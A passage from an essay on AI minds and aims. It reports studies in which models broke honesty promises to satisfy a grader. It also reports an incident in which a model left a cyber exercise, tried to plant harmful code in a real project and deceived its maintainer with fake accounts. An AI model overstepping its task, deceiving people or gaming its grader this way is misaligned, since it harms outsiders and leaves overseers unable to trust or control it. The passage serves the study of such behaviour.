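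Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a general defence of the view that AI systems have minds, though it takes no position on consciousness. They point out that people who talk to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon lose the impression that they are talking to someone, whereas with current models the impression lasts. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger. They see no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Conversation alone is unlikely to settle this dispute, since both sides expect good models to be convincing.

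### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's statements about its own aims are unreliable. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models followed a hint about the right answer but often did not mention the hint in their chain of thought. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what models believed and observed how the models behaved.

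A model that writes honest and useful code during training may do so because its developers want such code or because the grader rewards it. Its behaviour will be the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these aims apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. They could have said so in the prompt, but the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

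The researchers therefore trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how AI models behave, so the model could not produce the result by imitating behavior described in them.

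The documents had to cover both sides because, in early trials, a model that learned only that one party liked a certain style of code sometimes inferred that others liked it too. If the model then used that style, the researchers could not have told whose preference it was trying to satisfy.

In one experiment, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor. Here is how often it broke the promise:

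```
                           grader rewards   grader rewards
                             finishing         honesty        gap
Early in training .........     40%              24%        16 points
Late in training ..........     87%               9%        78 points
```

Both versions came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable. Neither had safety training, so we can't infer from these figures how often the finished o3 would break a promise. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

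A chess program would play the same moves on the island where whoever gives checkmate loses. Højmark and colleagues in effect told the model which rule it would be judged by, and the late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader would count as success. This dependence is better evidence of an aim than a sentence such as "I want a high score", which a model could copy from a story.

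The researchers also tested their method on three models whose aims they knew, because they had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In tests on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. This answers part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, since the study has a clear hypothesis and a comparison that could have refuted it.

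The documents changed some probabilities, but that is not a full explanation, because they described what people and graders wanted, and something in the model had to connect this with keeping or breaking a promise. The kind of aim involved is less clear. It might be the grader's approval for its own sake, or approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to the model. Højmark and colleagues say that their test does not distinguish between these. They also tested mainly coding tasks, where training had given the model the most reason to attend to a grader, so it may not have the same aim in ordinary conversation.

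### When the target was a real person

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious case, it left the exercise and tried to get harmful code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

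The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it believed this, it did not intend to harm a real person, just as an actor who fires what he believes is a prop gun does not intend to harm anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether the belief made a difference. To the summary the model relied on to continue its work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

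With about four additions indicating that the victim was real, most of the model's answers said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

These results suggest that the model was trying to complete its task and that harm to the maintainer was a side effect. Similarly, Anscombe's man at the pump knows the water is poisoned and carries on with his job. The fake accounts are different, because deceiving the maintainer was part of the method. People normally intend the means they choose as well as the end, so the evidence here supports "it intended to deceive" better than "it intended to harm". But if the model really took the maintainer for a simulated character, it intended to deceive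 only a character.

We can't be sure what the model believed the maintainer was. It gave its answers separately from the runs in which it attacked, so they don't show that it was thinking of the victim while attacking. When Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasoning of several models during attacks, they found explicit thoughts about real harm in 11% to 57% of the runs, depending on the model.

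The researchers also asked the models directly whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the replies. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant would have the file too. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. We would expect careless reasoning to err in both directions, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task affects what the model concludes. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

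The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that dismissed the added information was right about its situation, even if its arguments were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They think such awareness affected Mythos 5 much less and that their main findings about Mythos 5 stand.

Other models behaved differently in similar conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did.

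The models also differed in why they stopped. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. A burglar who goes home only because the door is locked still wants what is inside and will probably come back if he finds a key. By the same logic, we should expect Mythos 5 to attack more often when attacking is easier.

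Opus 5.5's aim is harder to determine. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Opus 5.5 may have held back because it did not want to attack outsiders, or because it expected the testers to disapprove. Højmark and colleagues' method might help distinguish these explanations, since it changes what a model believes without adding anything to the prompt that could reveal the test.
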